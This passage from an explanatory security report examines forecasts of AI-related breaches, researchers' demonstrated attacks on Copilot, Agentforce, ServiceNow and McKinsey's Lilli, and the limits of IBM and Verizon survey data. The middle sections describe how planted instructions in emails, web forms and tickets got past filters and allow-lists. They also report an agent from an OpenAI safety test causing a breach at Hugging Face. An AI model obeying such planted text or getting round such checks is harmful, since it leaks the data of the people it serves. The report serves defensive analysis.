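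Gartner gives reasons for expecting a rise. Its analyst Aaron Lord says that the designers of MCP put interoperability and ease of use first, so mistakes can surface in ordinary use. He advises companies to treat the combination that Willison calls the lethal trifecta as a "no-go zone". These are good reasons to expect more incidents, but they don't show whether the share in 2028 will be 25%, 12% or 60%.

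The forecast about response effort could come true without AI causing any more harm. If most of the software that companies build for themselves contains a model by 2028, then a stolen password for that software would count as an incident "involving" an AI application. Gartner argues that AI incidents take longer to resolve because most security teams lack a clear process for them. That would increase the effort per incident, but Gartner doesn't give the current share for AI applications in its release, so readers can't judge how big a change half would be.

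### One figure, two claims

In June 2026 Gartner (2026) forecast a figure of 25% by 2028 for breaches that "vector through agent-based attack surfaces". It named poor machine identities and a lack of context-aware policy controls as the causes. Its October 2024 forecast gave the same figure and date for a different kind of breach.

Gartner's 2024 wording concerns abused agents. Gartner explained it partly by saying that outsiders and disgruntled employees would create agents "to carry out nefarious activities". By that explanation, a criminal's own agent counts even if the victim has no AI, so the Spanish breach of September 2026 would qualify. The 2026 wording concerns how attackers get in, so it would probably exclude the Spanish breach. It would arguably include the Salesloft Drift thefts because they relied on stolen machine credentials, although nobody abused an agent.

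Whether the forecast comes true could depend on which wording is used. Suppose there are 1,000 breaches in 2028. In 150 of them, criminals use their own agents against companies that have none. In another 100, they hijack a company's agent through its weak credentials, and in 50 they steal tokens from an AI product without interacting with the model. The 2024 wording counts the first two groups, a total of 250 breaches, or exactly 25%. The 2026 wording counts the last two, a total of 150, or 15%.

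Gartner did not mention the earlier wording in June or explain why the figure had stayed the same. It may have made a new estimate that happened to match, but outsiders cannot tell because it published no method. The change in its reasons is more informative than the number. In 2024 the firm emphasised people who would build malicious agents, and by 2026 it emphasised the accounts and credentials that companies give their own agents.

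### Has Forrester's breach happened?

Forrester, a competing research firm, predicted a single event, which should be easier to check. Its *Predictions 2026* (2025) said, "An agentic AI deployment will cause a public breach and lead to employee dismissals." Forrester published the prediction at the start of October 2025, and it applied to 2026.

Forrester defined neither "breach" nor "deployment" in its public summary. In the same passage, it wrote that generative AI has already caused data breaches "or affected the integrity or availability" of sensitive data, so it is unclear whether Forrester counts destroyed data as a breach.

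Others described the predicted event slightly differently. Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* (2025) called it a publicly disclosed data breach, which is close to the original. SecurityBrief New Zealand's *Forrester forecasts agentic AI breaches & quantum spending surge by 2026* (2025) called it the first public breach of its kind. If destroying data counts as a breach, that version was wrong from the start, because the Replit deletion had become public that July. Chen (2026), in *Forrester Says an AI Agent Will Cause a Major Enterprise Breach*, added "major", which would make the forecast harder to fulfil.

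The best candidate from 2026 is the Hugging Face breach in July, which an agent from an OpenAI safety test caused and Hugging Face disclosed. If any organisation's use of an agent counts as a deployment, the first half of the forecast has come true. But Forrester was writing about companies that build agents into their workflows, especially customer-facing ones, so an internal test probably doesn't count. The Spanish case doesn't count under either definition, because the agent belonged to the attacker.

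The second half of the forecast requires that somebody lost their job over the breach. Nobody has established that in the Hugging Face case, and companies rarely announce such things. The predicted breach has happened if deployment is defined broadly, but the forecast as a whole remains unconfirmed.

Even if the prediction clearly came true, a company would learn little from it about its own risk. Suppose 10,000 companies run agents, and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of a public breach caused by its agent in a given year. The chance of at least one such breach is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. A forecaster could be nearly certain of a breach somewhere, even though Fennick's own risk was 0.1%. Predicting dismissals was bolder than predicting a breach.

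Forrester's *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025) does at least sort a selection of the firm's earlier forecasts into hits and misses. One hit was the forecast that TikTok would be neither banned nor sold in the United States in 2025, which anyone could check against news reports.

### Who benefits, and what the forecasts are good for

The forecasters have a commercial interest in these risks. After warning about cross-border use, Gartner predicted growth in the market for AI security and governance and advised companies to budget for such products. Forrester recommended its own security framework and offered clients a strategy planning session. Experian, which has a business unit for handling data breaches, forecast for 2026 that agents "could" overtake human error as the leading cause of breaches (Insurance Journal, *AI Agents Could Overtake Human Error as Leading Cause of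 Data Breaches*, 2026), a prediction that can't turn out wrong even if they don't.

Vendors then reuse the forecasts. By December 2024, the security company VikingCloud was offering Gartner's report on its website and listing the 25% figure among the highlights (*Gartner’s Top Strategic Predictions for 2025 and Beyond*, 2024). Chen, who leads marketing at a company that sells AI governance software, says that Forrester's prediction will come true and ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration.

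OWASP has commercial interests too. OWASP (2026) announced four new sponsors in the same press release as its revised list, and at least two of them sell security for AI systems. Several of the project's leaders work for security companies. But OWASP gives its lists away, and much of their advice, such as removing tools and permissions that an agent doesn't need, requires no new product. A commercial interest gives a firm a reason to choose a striking number, though it doesn't make the forecast false. The interest matters more when the firm doesn't explain where the number came from.

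Fennick shouldn't base its security budget on any of these percentages. If it spent a quarter of the budget on agents because of the 25%, it would be relying on a figure whose meaning changed within two years. Its own logs, and what an attacker could reach through its agent, are better guides. Survey figures on past breaches also help somewhat, although they have their own problems of definition.

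The forecasts are more useful as prompts for planning. Fennick might use the one about incident response to ask who could switch off the complaints agent on a Sunday, which tokens they would have to revoke, and whether the logs would show what the agent had sent. The company needs those answers whether AI applications take up half of all response work in 2028 or a twentieth. The security team can also go through the six kinds of breach and work out what it would do about each. The accidental kinds probably deserve extra time, given how much practitioners underrated misinformation when they voted.

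## Attacks that researchers demonstrated on products in use

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications, even though few recorded incidents involve it. One likely reason for the ranking is that researchers keep making it work on well-known products. In 2025 Aim Security did so with Microsoft 365 Copilot, Noma Security with Salesforce's Agentforce, and AppOmni with ServiceNow's Now Assist. In early 2026 CodeWall got into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey, without prompt injection. All four firms sell security products or services. No criminal is known to have used any of the four attacks.

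### From private report to publication

A researcher who finds a flaw in a product usually tells the vendor privately first, because publishing would show criminals how to attack customers who can't yet protect themselves. The vendor confirms and fixes the flaw, which is listed in a public register under a CVE number. The researcher and the vendor then publish the details, ideally on the same day.

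The handling of the Copilot flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, followed this order but took five months. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned, found the flaw in January 2025 and contacted Microsoft's security response centre. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then discovered further problems in May. Aim waited until the fix was complete and published its research on 11 June. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called the five months "on the (very) high side", and said part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of flaw to them. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

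Microsoft issues CVE numbers for its own products. It reserved the number for EchoLeak on 9 April, two months before the entry became public, according to GCVE's copy of the register's entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). On a severity scale from 0 to 10, Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The scores differ mainly because Microsoft judged that the flaw let an attacker reach beyond the faulty component, and the database's analysts did not. Neither score measures how likely an attack is, but the entry also has an automated forecast of that. In November 2026, 18 months after Microsoft fixed the service, the forecast put the chance of someone exploiting the flaw within 30 days at about 7%.

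### An email that Copilot obeyed

Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and Teams chats. The EchoLeak attack on it started with an ordinary-looking email from outside the company. If an employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the software could give the model that email along with internal documents. The email contained instructions to find the most sensitive item in the model's input and put it in the address of an image on the attacker's server. The employee's browser would then request the image, sending the item to the attacker.

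Microsoft had put a safeguard at each step. A classifier scanned incoming text for planted instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the browser loaded images only from approved addresses. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* how Aim got past all three. The researchers worded the email as a request to its human recipient, used a link format that the filter missed, and sent the image request through a Microsoft service on the approved list. They also got Copilot to leave the email out of its cited sources. The employee would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken image.

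The boundary between text from outsiders and the company's internal data failed. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation". It is another case of the confused deputy problem.

An attacker could have obtained anything in the model's input at that moment, such as the chat history or the documents Copilot had just retrieved, but not everything the employee could open. To get a particular contract, the attacker would have needed the employee to ask a question that made Copilot retrieve both the contract and the attacker's email. Aim improved the odds by writing one long email that covered many common office topics. EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click", which means that the victim didn't have to open a link or an attachment, though they still had to ask Copilot something.

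Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the flaw before it affected any customers. Gruss also knew of no evidence that anyone had targeted customers, though he told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations at risk. The US cyber security agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" in the CVE entry. These statements aren't three independent investigations. Microsoft runs the servers and is best placed to look for traces, but it has the most to lose from finding them. In its statement to Goldman, Microsoft didn't explain how it had checked.

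In their case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025), who were not involved in discovering the attack, call it the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system". Their timeline notes that nobody had exploited it in the wild, so the only people known to have taken data this way were the researchers who discovered it. The attack was also less novel than "first" suggests. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products".

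### A sales enquiry with instructions in it

Noma demonstrated an attack it named ForcedLeak on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. Many companies that use Salesforce also turn on Web-to-Lead, which turns enquiries on their public website into sales leads in the database. If a company used both, an attacker could type instructions into the description box of its enquiry form. The instructions would have no effect until a salesperson asked the agent about that lead. According to Information Security Buzz, the agent would then answer the question and also follow the attacker's instructions.

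The stolen data left through a web address, as in EchoLeak. Salesforce let the agent's output contact only approved domains, but one domain on its list had expired, so an outsider could take it over. This was an old-fashioned administrative mistake, and it would have mattered far less if the agent had ignored the form.

Salesforce acknowledged Noma's 28 July 2025 report within three days and began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents on 8 September, according to the timeline in Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce also re-secured the expired domain, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

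Both measures close the route by which data left. They don't stop an agent from following instructions entered in a form, so an attacker who finds another route can try again. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an April 2026 entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes further prompt injection attacks that got past patches and safety mechanisms and leaked data from Agentforce and from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents.

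ForcedLeak has no publicly known victim. In its opening sentence, SecurityWeek wrote only that attackers "could have" used the method, although the article's headline, *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, sounds like a report of a theft.

### A harmless agent that recruited a stronger one

Now Assist is a set of AI agents in ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use for IT support tickets. One agent can call another to help with a task. AppOmni reports that its researcher Aaron Costello used this feature to read a ticket he had no right to see.

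Costello gave an administrator two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents, one that sorted and summarised tickets and another that could read, create and change records. He also set up an ordinary user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket with instructions for any agent reading it to copy the contents of a second, restricted ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so alone. When the administrator asked the first agent to sort the ticket, the software brought in the second agent, which copied the restricted text into the user's ticket, and the user read it there. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

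Both agents ran with the administrator's permissions and differed only in their tools. The user who wrote the ticket had few rights. Limiting an assistant to the permissions of whoever is asking, the middle option in Fennick's table of ten systems, gives no protection here because the person asking was an administrator. The stricter rule, which lowers the model's privileges to those of the author of the text it reads, would have stopped the attack because the ticket's author couldn't open the second ticket.

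An attacker's reach depended on which tools the other agents in the team had. In further tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role and, where email was switched on, to send data out of the company.

ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello largely agreed about the cause, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". By default, ServiceNow puts agents that share a chat channel in the same team and lets them find one another. A company can separate the agents or require a person to approve each sensitive action. AppOmni says the attack succeeds only when the tools run without such approval.

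This outcome is arguably worse for customers than EchoLeak's. No setting could have protected a company from EchoLeak, according to Ravia, but Microsoft's fix then protected everyone at once. Each Now Assist customer has to learn that the defaults are risky and change them, so there is no date after which the attack stopped working for everyone. AppOmni's article doesn't name any victims.

Costello later reported a different problem in ServiceNow that let an attacker impersonate a user. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* explains that one of the built-in agents could create records in any database table. An attacker impersonating an administrator could have used that agent to create a new account with full rights. The attacker would already have had access and would not have needed to trick the model.

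### McKinsey's Lilli

The attack on Lilli used an even older method, SQL injection, in which a database runs a visitor's text as part of a command. Lilli's developers had applied the usual fix, parameterised queries, to the values in each request but not to the names of the fields. In a request with a field called "customer" and the value "Marsh Farm", the software would have handled "Marsh Farm" safely but pasted the word "customer" into the command. Someone who changed the field name could therefore change the command.

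CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says that its AI agent found the flaw on 28 February 2026. The agent started with only a domain name and found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which software accepts requests. Twenty-two required no login, and one of these had the flaw. The database's error messages repeated the field names, and the agent used these messages across 15 attempts to work out how the command was built. CodeWall says it had full access to the production database within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in model usage.

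CodeWall reported the flaw on 1 March. McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day, and CodeWall published its findings on 9 March. McKinsey then said that its investigation, with help from an outside forensics firm, had found "no evidence" that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed clients' data or confidential information.

| Claim | Where it comes from | What is disputed or unclear |
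|---|---|---|
| 46.5 million chat messages | CodeWall, which calls them accessible | How many the agent read, if any |
| 728,000 files | CodeWall, which lists them by type | A person close to McKinsey says the files were stored separately and "never at risk" |
| 95 writable system prompts | Later commentary | CodeWall counted 95 configurations and said separately that the prompts were in the writable database |
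| Full read and write access in two hours | CodeWall | CodeWall published too little technical detail to confirm it |

Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, considers the flaw credible but says that CodeWall did not clearly distinguish between the data it could have reached, the data it opened and the data it copied. To copy 46.5 million messages in two hours, the agent would have had to extract roughly 6,500 a second through a flaw that normally allows only slow extraction. The agent much more likely counted the messages than copied them. CodeWall says that it accessed only the minimum needed to confirm the findings.

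McKinsey's statement is compatible with that, but it covers only client data, not employees' messages on other subjects or McKinsey's own research, which CodeWall also claims to have reached. The finding of "no evidence" also depends on what the logs recorded. Still, CodeWall says staff used Lilli to discuss client work, so an agent that read many messages would almost certainly have seen client information. If McKinsey's logs were good, the agent probably read very few messages.

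The account of the files became less accurate as others repeated it. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* described a list of 728,000 file names and quoted a person close to McKinsey. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) instead reported access to "728,000 confidential files". It also gave the figure of 95 writable prompts.

In the Lilli case, unlike the other three, CodeWall tested a company's live system with real data in it. CodeWall says a real employee's identifier appeared during the attack, so the agent saw at least a little personal data. Whether this was a breach depends on whether CodeWall had permission. McKinsey's public disclosure policy sets out how outside researchers may test its systems and report flaws. Price told The Stack that he considers the policy explicit authorisation, and that McKinsey's staff had corrected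 the article and agreed the publication date. Kiledjian replies that nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli, and that such a policy isn't blanket permission to explore a production database.

### When an attacker can rewrite the instructions

D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, argues that the attack on Lilli exploited an ordinary application security failure that happened to expose an AI system. Kiledjian agrees, and they are clearly right about how the researchers got in, which thirty-year-old advice would have prevented. But the consequences could have been unusual, because the database also held Lilli's system prompts, the standing instructions that McKinsey's developers gave the model.

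Someone who could write to that database could have changed how Lilli answered every consultant. They might have told it to leave certain risks out of its financial analyses or to drop its rules about confidential documents. CodeWall does not claim to have changed any prompts, but says a change would have left "no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute, since a company may well log database changes or keep old versions of its prompts.

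Editing the system prompt would give an attacker more control than a prompt injection does. Text planted in an email competes with the developers' instructions, and a well-trained model will often follow the developers' instructions instead. But the model would treat an edited system prompt as coming from the developers, so training it to prioritise their instructions, one of the better defences against injection, would help the attacker. The edit would also affect every user until someone noticed, whereas EchoLeak needed each victim to ask a suitable question.

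| | Who could start the attack | Whose access it used | Time from report to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Anyone who could email an employee | The employee who asked Copilot | Four to five months |
| ForcedLeak | Anyone who could fill in a web form | The agent that answered the salesperson | Six weeks |
| Now Assist | A user who could file a ticket | The administrator who ran the agent | No fix, only clearer documentation |
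| Lilli | Anyone on the internet | The application's own database connection | One day |

The first three attacks work because a model follows text that it should treat only as data, which probably explains the last column. McKinsey's developers had a known remedy for SQL injection and could apply it overnight. Microsoft and Salesforce had no such remedy for prompt injection, so they had to find and close the particular routes the researchers had used. Gruss said a lasting fix would mean redesigning agents to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The comparison is a little unfair, since Lilli is one company's internal tool and Microsoft had to change a product that many thousands of organisations use.

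A company like Fennick therefore needs two kinds of test. A conventional security test would look for endpoints without a login, although McKinsey's own scanners had missed the flaw in Lilli for two years. The second test would send a polite email with instructions for the assistant, which a conventional test probably wouldn't include.

### How researchers choose their targets

A demonstration such as EchoLeak proves that an attack was possible on one real product, with particular settings, at one time. It doesn't show how many attempts failed first, how often the attack would work at other companies, or whether any criminal has tried it. The lack of known victims doesn't rule out criminal use, because a victim of EchoLeak would have had little to notice.

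A reader also can't estimate the danger by counting demonstrations, because researchers don't pick products at random. Aim chose Copilot, one of the most widely used assistants. CodeWall's founder asked a model for high-profile organisations with public disclosure policies and got McKinsey as a suggestion. A company without such a policy is less likely to appear in this research, even if its systems are less secure.

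Suppose that 30% of large vendors' products and 60% of the agents that small companies build for themselves have a serious flaw. If researchers test 50 of the vendors' products and 5 of the small companies' agents, they will find about 15 flawed products and 3 flawed agents. Published reports would then list five times as many flawed products from large vendors as flawed agents from small companies, even though the vendors' products are half as likely to be flawed.

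Commercial interest also affects which attacks researchers report. AppOmni's article recommends its AgentGuard product, Ravia's recommends Aim's guardrails, and CodeWall's invites companies to become early customers. Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform, according to SecurityWeek. These firms gain most from attacks that are new, dramatic and relevant to what they sell, so they rarely report spending months on a product and finding nothing. The attacks were still real, and Microsoft, Salesforce and McKinsey all changed their systems in response.

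Official registers only partly correct this bias. EchoLeak has a CVE number, and ForcedLeak's was still pending when Noma published, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical flaw in Salesforce Agentforce enables data exfiltration through AI agent exploitation*. ServiceNow considered the Now Assist behaviour intended, so there was no flaw to register. The CVE register covers products available to the public, so an internal tool like Lilli normally gets no number. The same would be true of anything Fennick built for itself.

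Incident records can also count demonstrations as harm. OECD's *AI Agent Breaches McKinsey's Internal AI Platform, Exposing Sensitive Data* (2026) labels CodeWall's test "a clear harm to property". Its AI-generated summary says that the agent gained access to all 46.5 million messages and that "no client data was compromised". The summary thus states CodeWall's claim as fact and does the same with a stronger version of McKinsey's claim, which was only that investigators had found no evidence of compromise.

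## What company surveys and breach datasets show

The demonstrated attacks do not show how often companies' own AI systems are harmed. Most published answers rely on two annual reports. One, from IBM, is a study of breached organisations that the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out for it. The other, from the telecoms company Verizon, pools case records from investigators, police forces, insurers and others. Both now include figures on AI, which people often cite as evidence for things that neither company measured.

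### Who answers IBM's questions

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, Ponemon recruited only organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Its researchers interviewed 3,470 people who knew about the breaches at these 600 organisations, such as heads of security and finance. They left out very small and very large breaches, so each breach in the study involved between 2,960 and 113,620 records.

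Ponemon chose the organisations by judgement rather than at random. IBM therefore warns that margins of error don't apply to the results, and believes the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security programmes. The next study, which IBM (2026) announced in July, covered 602 organisations and breaches from March 2025 to February 2026. Ponemon draws a new sample each year, so differences between the two studies don't show how any particular company changed.

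The table lists the main AI figures and the approximate numbers of organisations, calculated from the percentages. Several of the 2026 figures come from ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of that year's report.

| | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations, all breached | 600 | 602 |
| Reported an AI-related breach | 13% (78) | 21% (126) |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% (76) | 92% (116) |
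| Reported a security incident involving shadow AI | 20% (120) | 43% (259) |
| Average cost of a breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Average cost where shadow AI was involved | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |

An AI-related breach here is one caused by a security incident involving the organisation's own AI model or application. In 2025, a further 8% of organisations didn't know whether they had had one.

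### The 78 organisations behind the 97%

The most striking AI finding of the 2025 study was that 97% of 78 organisations, or about 76, lacked proper access controls. If three more had had them, the figure would have been 94%. In 2026, about 116 of 126 organisations lacked them, or 92%. Both samples were small and chosen by judgement, so the fall may not reflect a real change.

More detailed findings rest on even fewer organisations. Of the 78 in 2025, about 13 (17%) reported prompt injection, about 23 reported a compromised app, plug-in or API (an interface through which programs exchange data), and about 19 reported model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's training data from its answers. Nineteen is a high count for an attack that is hard to carry out and hard to notice. Similarly, 21% reported model evasion, an attack that IBM calls "relatively rare". Some respondents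 may have picked whichever label sounded closest to what had happened. If so, the count for prompt injection is also doubtful.

The share of the AI-related incidents that compromised data is also unclear. IBM (2025) put it at 60% in its press release. The chart in the full report shows unauthorised access to sensitive data at 31% and loss of data integrity at 29%. These add up to 60%, but respondents could choose more than one answer. If IBM added the two, the true share could be as low as 31%.

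ComplexDiscovery uses "access controls" to mean role-based access and multifactor authentication on the models themselves. These control who can use a model but do little to limit what the model can access. They would have helped against the attack on McKinsey's Lilli, but not against EchoLeak, which relied on a legitimate employee's question.

### The missing comparison group

IBM's 2025 study included only organisations that had had a breach, so it can't support IBM's conclusion that "ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached". Suppose 10,000 companies use AI, 100 of them have an AI-related breach in a year, and 97 of those 100 had no access controls. Whether companies without controls were breached more often depends on how many of the 10,000 lacked them. If 9,700 did, the breach rate was 1% both with and without controls.

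| Companies without controls | Companies with controls | Breach rate without | Breach rate with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.94% | 0.06% |
| 9,700 | 300 | 1% | 1% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 0.98% | 3% |

In the top row, companies without controls have breaches 32 times as often as companies with them. In the middle row, both groups have breaches equally often, and in the bottom row, companies with controls have breaches more often. A survey of only the 100 affected companies would find that 97% lacked controls in all three cases. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how many unaffected companies also lacked controls, and the 2025 report does not include that figure.

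IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) comes closer, reporting that only 40% of all the organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. If that question measured the same thing as the 92%, ten of the about 241 organisations with controls (4%) had an AI-related breach, compared with 116 of the roughly 361 without them (32%). The breach rate would then be about eight times as high without controls, which would be the best evidence in either study that these controls help.

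The two questions probably didn't measure the same thing, though, because one was about "proper" controls and the other about any use of controls. A manager whose AI system has just been attacked is likely to say its controls weren't proper, even if he would have called them adequate a week earlier, and that would exaggerate the difference. Some of the 361 may also have had little AI to protect, which would make going without controls look safer than it is.

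Studying only breached companies can distort the comparison in another way. If ten of 1,000 companies with AI access controls and ten of 1,000 without them had an AI-related breach, the controls would make no difference. But if the companies with controls had better security generally, only 40 of them might have some other kind of breach, compared with 90 of those without. Among breached companies, 20% of those with controls (ten of 50) and 10% of those without (ten of 100) would then have had an AI-related breach, so the controls would appear to double the risk. Because this bias makes controls look less effective than they are, hindsight and the difference in wording cast more doubt on IBM's figures.

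### What counts as a shadow AI incident

IBM defines shadow AI as "the use of AI without employer approval or oversight". In 2025 the researchers asked, "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" Twenty percent said yes, 69% said no and 11% were unsure.

An organisation could answer "yes" even if shadow AI didn't cause the breach that brought it into the study, and even if the shadow AI incident leaked no data. Suppose a clerk pastes a company's customer list into a private chat account and the IT department notices. Later that year, a thief steals a company laptop full of invoices. Ponemon could recruit the company because of the laptop, and the company could truthfully answer yes because of the clerk. Yet IBM also describes the 20% as organisations that "suffered a breach due to" shadow AI incidents, and elsewhere as a share of all breaches. Only 44% of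 the organisations with such an incident said that it had compromised data, which is about 53 organisations, or 9% of the sample.

ComplexDiscovery reports the 2026 figure of 43% as a share of the organisations studied, while Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports it as a share of security incidents. If Fennick had 20 security incidents in a year and one involved shadow AI, Fennick would count as an affected organisation in the first measure, but only one of its 20 incidents would count in the second.

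Part of the rise from 20% to 43% is probably real. Even if every organisation that was unsure in 2025 had had an incident, the 2025 figure would have been only 31%. Better checking doesn't seem to explain the rise either, because the proportion of organisations that reported regular audits for unapproved AI fell from 34% to 29%. But Ponemon recruited different organisations for the two surveys, and how much this contributed to the rise is unknown.

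Both figures may be too low. In 2025 only 37% of organisations had an AI governance policy, and about a third of those regularly audited for unapproved tools. Unless many organisations without a policy also did so, only about 13% of the whole sample ran these audits, and most of the 69% that reported no incident did not. ComplexDiscovery suggests checking network traffic, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions, since a written policy doesn't show who is using which tools.

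The costs are even harder to interpret. In 2025, breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with high levels of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none. Company size may explain some of the $670,000 difference, which IBM presents as an added cost of shadow AI. Large companies probably have both more employees using unapproved tools and more expensive breaches, whatever the cause. IBM acknowledges that its analysis leaves out organisational characteristics that might explain the results.

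AI-related breaches cost $4.46 million on average in 2025, almost the same as breaches in general. For 2026, *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) gives averages of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for those without. If every organisation falls into one of these two groups, about 46% must have had an incident involving AI to produce the overall average of $4.99 million. Only 21% had an AI-related breach in IBM's sense, so "involving AI" must cover something broader, perhaps shadow AI as well.

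### What employees send to outside AI services

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) has better evidence on how data leaks through shadow AI. It covers incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. It found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users did so through non-corporate accounts. The previous year's figure was 72%, according to IT Brew's *Verizon's DBIR sees more self-inflicted GenAI troubles* (2025).

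The share of AI users with private accounts fell from 72% to 67%, but their number rose because more employees used AI. If Fennick matched these averages, 45 of its 300 employees would have used AI in the earlier year, about 32 of them through private accounts. A year later, 135 would have used it, about 90 of them through private accounts.

Verizon states in the report that the 45% includes authorised and unauthorised use. It nevertheless says in its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), that use of unapproved shadow AI "tripled to 45%". The share on private accounts is a better guide to shadow AI but still a rough one, because someone may use an approved tool through a private account or sign up for an unapproved one with a work address.

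Verizon examined 858,440 events in which data loss prevention software flagged data going to generative AI tools. Companies install this software to detect confidential material being sent outside the company. Source code was the most common type of data flagged, followed by images and structured data such as tables. Research and technical documents made up 3.2% of the events. Shadow AI was the third most common unintentional insider action that the software caught, and its share had quadrupled in a year.

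These are policy violations, and Verizon doesn't claim that an outsider read the code. The software may count 50 events when a developer pastes the same file 50 times while looking for an error. Code is probably easier to recognise automatically than a paragraph about next year's prices, so the ranking may partly reflect what the software is good at finding. Companies without such software aren't in the data.

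Employees can also leak data without pasting anything. In *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Munera (2026) highlights the finding that more than 15% of users at the average company had unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. Some of these extensions keep information about the pages a user visits, including internal ones. At Fennick, a sales assistant who installed one to summarise news articles might also be sharing every customer record she opens.

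IBM's findings on shadow AI look different from Verizon's. Customers' personal data was the type most often compromised, in 65% of breaches involving shadow AI, compared with 53% of all breaches. The two findings can both be true because Verizon counts what employees try to send, and developers send code many times a day. IBM asked what a breach had exposed, so a single mistake with a customer database is enough to count.

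### How 31% became an AI figure

Verizon analysed more than 31,000 security incidents, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches. Its main finding was that attackers now get in most often by exploiting software vulnerabilities, which accounted for 31% of breaches, compared with 13% for stolen or misused credentials. Several outlets reported this as a finding about AI, including Reuters in its headline *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026). Hackread reported in *Verizon DBIR* (2026) that AI had helped hackers in 31% of recent breaches, and ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber response team, used a similar headline, *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks*.

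Verizon's 31% is the share of breaches in which the attacker first got in through a software flaw, whether or not they used AI. It represents about 6,200 of 19,905 breaches where the method of entry was known, excluding those caused by error or insider misuse.

Verizon's press release probably caused the confusion. In it, Verizon wrote that 31% of breaches "start with vulnerability exploitation in an AI world" and then described how AI speeds up attacks. Reuters repeated the phrase about an AI world almost word for word.

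Exploitation was already rising before this. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) put it at 20%, up by a third from the year before, and attributed part of the growth to attacks on devices at the edge of company networks through flaws that had no fix yet. In 2025 companies fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities that attackers were known to exploit, down from 38%. AI may well have contributed to the rise in exploitation, but Verizon doesn't estimate by how much.

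The report's evidence on attackers' use of AI comes from a separate source. Munera says it covers 793 users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, whom Anthropic took action against for breaking its rules. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the underlying analysis. Most of the users wanted help with well-known techniques, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved rare ones. The analysis does not show how many of the 22,000 breaches involved AI.

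Verizon's key findings also don't include a count of breaches that came through a victim's own AI system, the number Fennick would most like to know. The data may include such breaches under other headings. Munera notes that Verizon classifies the Salesloft Drift thefts as third-party breaches, a category that makes up 48% of the total.

### Why survey rates differ so much

Companies that sell AI security run their own surveys, and the results vary widely. HiddenLayer, which protects AI models, found in 2026 that 76% of organisations considered shadow AI a definite or probable problem, according to the security newsletter Exposure Brief (2026). This figure measures opinion, so it may include organisations that have had no incident.

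Exposure Brief also reports that one in eight companies in the survey had AI breaches linked to agents. That seems high, because it would make breaches through agents alone about as common as all AI-related breaches in IBM's 2025 study, which covered only organisations that had suffered a breach. The one in eight may instead be a share of breaches, like the newsletter's next figure, 35% for malware in public collections of models. In that case, if 20% of companies had an AI breach, only 2.5% of companies would have had one through an agent.

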